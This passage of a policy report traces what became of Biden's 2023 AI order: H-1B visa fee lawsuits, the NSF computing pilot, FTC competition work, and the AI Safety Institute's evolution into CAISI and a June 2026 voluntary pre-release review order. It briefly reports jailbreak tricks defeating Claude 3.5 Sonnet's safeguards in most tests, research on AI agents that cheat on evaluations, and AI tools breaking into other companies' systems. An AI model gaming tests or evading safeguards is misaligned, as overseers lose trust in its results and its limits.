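| 24 July 2026 | An appeals court in Boston refuses to suspend the Massachusetts ruling |
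| 25 August 2026 | The administration proposes a regulation with a fee of $103,265 |
| 18 September 2026 | Trump extends the original fee for a year |
| By 1 October 2026 | A judge in California also rules against the fee |

The Boston court refused because the administration had not shown that it was likely to prove it had the power to charge the fee, according to Mehta (2026), in *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*. The California judge relied on a narrower ground, that agencies had ignored the required rulemaking procedure, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*. After that ruling, the fee was blocked, but a higher court could still side with the judge in Washington. Trump's extension of the fee runs until 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign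 hiring* (2026).

The proposed regulation would avoid the procedural problem, because the public can comment on it first. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) justifies the charge as a way to recover some of the cost of the immigration system. If employers filled all 85,000 places, the charge would raise about $8.8 billion a year, far more than it costs to process those petitions, so opponents could still argue that it is a tax.

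The regulation would also cover every petition that counts toward the annual limit, so it appears to include foreign graduates of American universities, who are mostly exempt from the current fee. Universities and many nonprofit laboratories are outside the limit and would not have to pay. The permanent version could be considerably worse for AI companies than the current fee, but academic researchers would be better off.

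### The research resource

NSF opened the pilot on 24 January 2024, four days before the deadline. Ten other federal agencies took part, along with 25 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organizations. The Energy Department and NSF provided time on government supercomputers. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the companies that offered access to their models.

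Researchers applied by describing their project and the computing it needed. Reviewers matched successful applicants with a supercomputer, cloud credits or a model, so the pilot distributed access to many separate systems instead of building a new one. NSF announced the first 35 projects in May 2024. By October the pilot had served more than 150 teams in 34 states, according to the White House, with projects on detecting deepfakes, medical diagnosis and new materials. The total passed 400 in 2025.

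Donations let NSF start quickly without an appropriation for the full plan, but they left the pilot dependent on companies that could stop giving. The companies also benefited, since students who learn on Nvidia's chips or Microsoft's cloud may keep using them. The pilot did little to close the gap with industry. The two largest corporate pledges totaled $50 million, less than 2 percent of the task force's $2.6 billion plan, while leading companies were spending billions of dollars a year on computing.

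Trump's AI Action Plan adopted the program in July 2025 and recommended a "lean and sustainable" operation with more technology company partnerships. NSF then invited proposals to run a permanent operations center, with up to $35 million available. The money was for coordinating and supporting access, not for buying a large new supercomputer.

In November 2025 Trump launched a larger program than the pilot, the Genesis Mission, which connects the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data for use with AI. The department had already announced a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips for its Argonne laboratory. Genesis serves the government's own scientific priorities first, whereas the task force had wanted a resource for researchers and students across the country.

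Congress could give the resource a firmer basis by passing the CREATE AI Act, which would establish it in law. The bill had sponsors from both parties in 2023. Representative Jay Obernolte reintroduced it with a Democrat in March 2025, although he was a leading critic of the order's use of the Defense Production Act and had pressed Commerce Secretary Raimondo about it.

### Competition

Smaller AI developers and antitrust campaigners wanted the government to stop a few companies from controlling chips, cloud computing and data. In section 5.3 of the order, Biden told agencies to promote competition when they make AI policy, but he only encouraged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to consider using its powers.

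Lina Khan, who chaired the commission, had already argued in May 2023 that it should prevent large technology companies from dominating AI. In January 2024 the commission demanded information from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about their partnerships. Its staff reported a year later, three days before Biden left office, that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and talent. The report did not break up any partnership, and given Khan's views, the commission would probably have looked into these deals even without the order.

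The 2025 Action Plan took the opposite approach and recommended reviewing FTC investigations begun under Biden for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". Section 5.3 of the executive order also called on Commerce to give startups access to a new national semiconductor center. In August 2025 the department took back up to $7.4 billion from the nonprofit that ran the center, calling the arrangement unlawful.

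### Why the computing program fared better

Supporters made the same argument about China for visas and computing, and many of the same companies wanted both, so neither fact can explain why the outcomes differed. The Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, failed to block the visa fee with its own lawsuit, although the states later succeeded.

The politics of immigration explain more of the difference between the visa and computing measures. Sharing computing power with a university doesn't obviously harm anyone, while critics of the H-1B visa believe it takes jobs from Americans and lowers their pay. The visa also divided Trump's supporters. In December 2024, Elon Musk publicly defended it and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, attacked it. Trump initially sided with Musk but imposed the H-1B fee nine months later.

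Both sides of the debate over admitting foreign specialists cited national security. The 2021 commission had used it to argue for admitting more. In the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), Trump claimed that abuse of the H-1B had "undermined both our economic and national security". China, meanwhile, introduced a visa for young science and technology graduates that does not require a job offer. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, warned the administration that it was driving away the people Beijing wanted to attract.

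The law also made the visa measures easier to undermine. Congress has given presidents broad authority to restrict entry, so Trump could impose the fee without first repealing any of Biden's rules, even if judges later decided he had gone too far. He could have ended the computing pilot too, but he had little reason to, because it was cheap, companies supplied much of it, and Republicans in Congress liked it. A program on the scale of the task force's plan would have had to compete for money every year, while Trump was proposing to cut NSF's budget by more than half.

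## The federal AI testing institute and voluntary review before release

Like the computing pilot, the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, outlasted Biden's order. The Commerce Department set it up just after Biden signed the order, and the Trump administration has kept it but renamed it twice. In June 2026 Trump also invited developers to let federal agencies examine their most capable models before release. In that respect he went further than Biden's order, which required reports about large models but gave officials no access to them.

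### How the institute began

Vice President Harris announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after the signing, while she was in Britain for an international summit on AI safety. The order does not mention the institute, but in section 4.1 Biden had told NIST to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to help provide places to test models. Commerce put the institute inside NIST to do that work. The institute relied on NIST's existing legal powers, so Trump's revocation of the order did not close it.

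There is little public evidence of who lobbied for the institute. In April 2023 Anthropic asked Congress to give NIST $15 million more for measuring AI systems, but it wanted a larger program at NIST and did not propose a new institute. The British example may have mattered more. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a similar British body on 26 October, six days before Vice President Harris announced the US institute. The two governments had been preparing for the AI Safety Summit for months, so their plans may have developed together.

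Lobbying to fund the institute and give it a permanent legal basis is easier to trace. In March 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million, far less than the White House wanted for the following year. That October more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to write the institute into law, in a letter organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation and a technology trade association. Committees in both chambers had already approved bills to do so, including one by Representative Obernolte, a Republican critic of the order, but Congress passed neither.

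People worried about existential risk also gained a place inside the institute. Its first head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. Press reports described objections to him among NIST staff before Commerce announced his appointment in April 2024. His appointment shows that this coalition had access to the institute's work, but not that it had persuaded Commerce to create the institute.

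### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give it access to major new models before and after their release. The institute would also work with the companies on ways to evaluate models and reduce their risks. It planned to suggest improvements to them jointly with the British institute.

The order's reporting duty depended on tests that the companies ran themselves, while the agreements allowed government staff to run their own. But the agreements were voluntary, and the institute could not delay a release or make a company fix a problem.

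The American and British governments' first joint evaluation was of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The testers examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. The American team found that publicly known tricks defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases, as they had with other companies' models. The two institutes published their findings in November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. They published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December.

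Outsiders therefore learned something they would not have learned from the order's confidential reports. But they learned it too late to affect the release, and the companies decided what to do about the results.

### The change to CAISI

The institute's future was uncertain when Trump took office. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and the administration left the institute out of an AI summit in Paris that month. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement renaming the institute kept its responsibilities largely the same, including work with other countries. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" from its name.

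Lutnick had said at an awards ceremony a week earlier that people want somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" but that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The old institute had not regulated models either, so the change he described was smaller than the new name implied.

According to NIST (2025), the center stayed inside the agency and kept its voluntary agreements and tests, but its mission changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the current mission. Staff are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They also assess foreign models for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The current mission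 omits two parts of the original plan, standards for authenticating AI-generated content and work on harms that AI was already causing.

Some of this began under Biden, and Trump's officials revised it, as they did OMB's rules for the government's own AI. In November 2024 the institute formed a group with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and other agencies to test models for national security risks. Lutnick called CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, a role that Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 had given the institute in almost the same words.

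The word "demonstrable" could exclude loss of human control, the main concern of existential-risk organizations, because much of the argument about that risk concerns future systems. But the center still covers at least one related subject. Its website features research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which can make test results unreliable.

The institute started with $10 million, and the center still gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center has also lost staff, including several leaders in quick succession. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

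### Why companies wanted to keep it

Americans for Responsible Innovation credited the survival of the institute's "core mission" to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public, according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The group had campaigned for the institute, so it had a reason to describe the outcome this way. But the October 2024 letter confirms that industry did support the institute, and OpenAI was still asking policymakers for more money for the center in 2026.

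Companies had several reasons to want voluntary testing. A private laboratory can't easily judge whether a model's answers would help build a weapon, because some of the relevant knowledge is classified, and the center could bring in agencies that have it. A good result from a government tester may also reassure customers. The tests put little burden on the companies, since they could refuse them.

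In March 2025, OpenAI openly proposed that companies cooperating with a federal testing body should get relief from state laws on frontier models. A voluntary federal center was therefore also useful to companies as an argument against binding rules elsewhere. This helps explain why some Republicans who disliked Biden's order supported an institute with "safety" in its name.

### Mythos and the May 2026 draft

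In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited access to it. Anthropic shared it with the government and, through Project Glasswing, with selected technology companies and banks that could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the White House then stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access. Kahn calls this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for one model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but officials did not apply the same scrutiny to it.

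Officials spent weeks negotiating a more general system, and the agencies competed to run it. Commerce wanted to keep CAISI in charge of evaluating models, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job. CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the most advanced knowledge of cyberattacks. Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos.

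Trump's advisers also disagreed about how strict the system should be. Kevin Hassett, who directed the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him. Under the draft that reached Trump, companies could voluntarily give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported it.

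Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and technology executives were already traveling to Washington for the ceremony. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had reportedly said at a briefing that week that he would not oppose the plan. But he called Trump to object, as did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and Trump postponed the signing. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

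Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Kahn, citing Politico, reports that he also objected, more seriously, that voluntary review might work like a license in practice and slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory.

The first objection has some merit. A company that refused a review might fear losing government business, or taking all the blame if its model caused harm. But the White House was already deciding, without any published procedure, who could use Mythos. Canceling the draft would not have ended such pressure, and a general framework might have made it more predictable. Musk and Zuckerberg also had a commercial interest, because both were developing advanced models that the government might want to examine. OpenAI and Anthropic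 supported the draft despite having the same interest.

Other Trump supporters wanted stricter rules. That week Steve Bannon and more than 60 others asked him in an open letter to test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters favored government testing and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. The group was campaigning for such measures, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

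### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), 12 days after the canceled ceremony. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found its text nearly identical to a leaked draft Politico had published on 22 May. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), identifies two notable changes. The government's access period fell from 90 days to 30, and Trump added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

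The callers can therefore take credit for the delay and probably for the shorter period, although some industry officials had wanted only 14 days. The licensing clause was already in the May draft, so they can't take credit for it.

Under section 3 of the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the model qualifies, the developer can let the government use it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

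The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public release may come much later. The arrangement closely resembles what Anthropic had done with Mythos, except that the government now has a formal role in choosing who gets early access.

The table compares it with the reporting duties in Biden's order.

| | Section 4.2 of Biden's order (2023) | Section 3 of Trump's order (June 2026) |
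|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Trigger | Computing used in training, as an interim test | The NSA director's decision, based on a classified cyber benchmark |
| What the government gets | Reports on training plans, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
| When | From the planning of a training run onward | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
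| Lead agencies | Commerce, consulting State, Defense, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence | Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security; Commerce is consulted |
| Risks covered | Biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, use of tools to influence events, self-replication | Cyberattacks |
| Licensing | Not required, but not ruled out | The section does not authorize any mandatory license or approval |

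Each trigger misses some models that the other covers. A small, efficient model that was very good at hacking could have fallen below Biden's threshold, but the NSA could designate it under Trump's order. A large model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would have met Biden's test, but the NSA has no basis for designating it under Trump's order. CAISI can still test such a model for biological risks under its own voluntary agreements.

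The order's clause on mandatory licensing prevents officials from reading section 3 as permission to create a license. This is narrower than Lennett's claim that the order "explicitly forbids" mandatory licensing. Congress could still require a license, and a later president could replace the order, so the clause only partly addresses Sacks's second objection. The government also kept its other powers, including the export controls that Commerce applied to two of Anthropic's models that same month.

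Some critics thought the order did too little, while others thought it gave officials too much power. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer, who had opposed Biden's order, called the voluntary label a "fiction" and warned that officials could use such open-ended orders to influence many other aspects of AI, including content. Sanders is right that a company can decline to take part. Thierer's warning is harder to assess because the order left most of the details to a framework that the public has not seen.

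### The unpublished framework

The lead agencies had 60 days to design the framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was finished but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the tests measure hacking ability and that the official did not explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report results. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems.

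The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that groups from the left and right wanted the administration to publish it. The administration had shown it mainly to large companies and largely left out open-source developers. The reported exemption for open-weight models makes that omission less harmful, but a small company with a closed model would still know less than its larger competitors about what to expect from a review.

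The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. It soon received 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The group reached an agreement with the government in September, but in a letter at the end of October, the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

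There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, because a detailed list of hacking tests could help attackers and companies that wanted to train a model to pass. The case is much weaker for keeping the general procedure secret, such as who sees the results and what happens after a bad one. Protect Democracy's lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, argued that secrecy invites corruption and lets through mistakes that outsiders could have caught.

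### The task force and CAISI's position

At the end of September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members the Associated Press listed came from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

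The task force has roughly the coordinating role of Biden's White House AI Council, but Trump put an intelligence chief in charge instead of a domestic policy aide. Neither the accord nor the task force created a way to check whether companies keep their promises, and ABC News reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

The task force's name comes from Trump's campaign to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. In *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) describes the Homeland Security secretary correcting a reporter's use of "AI" during a nationwide halt to flights. The campaign is probably also why CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in the fall.

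The center has a role in the testing framework, but it has lost some of its independence. In the spring, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with Commerce.

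The center had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some critics told ABC News that the White House might change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but without published reports like those the institute released in 2024, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether political pressure had affected the results.

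A statute would give the center a firmer basis. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved another Obernolte bill to write the center into law and authorize funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Under such a law, the White House might still be able to direct the center's work or decide what it publishes.

### Which coalition gained

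National security specialists are the group that most plausibly gained. They had wanted the government to know more about the most capable models, and the NSA can now examine some of them before release. The June order's risks, lead agencies and classified benchmark also fit their priorities. But the order is poor evidence that their lobbying worked, because Mythos gave officials a reason to act that they did not have in 2023.

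Existential-risk organizations gained less. They had long wanted someone outside the companies to test models before release, and the government now does some of that. But the review is voluntary, covers only cyberattacks and gives nobody the power to stop a release, a power the Future of Life Institute asked about in its poll.

Anthropic and OpenAI got a form of federal testing they supported, without a licensing requirement. Sacks and the executives who called Trump shortened the review but did not prevent it. Neither the June order nor the center's current mission covers discrimination, so civil rights groups got nothing from either.
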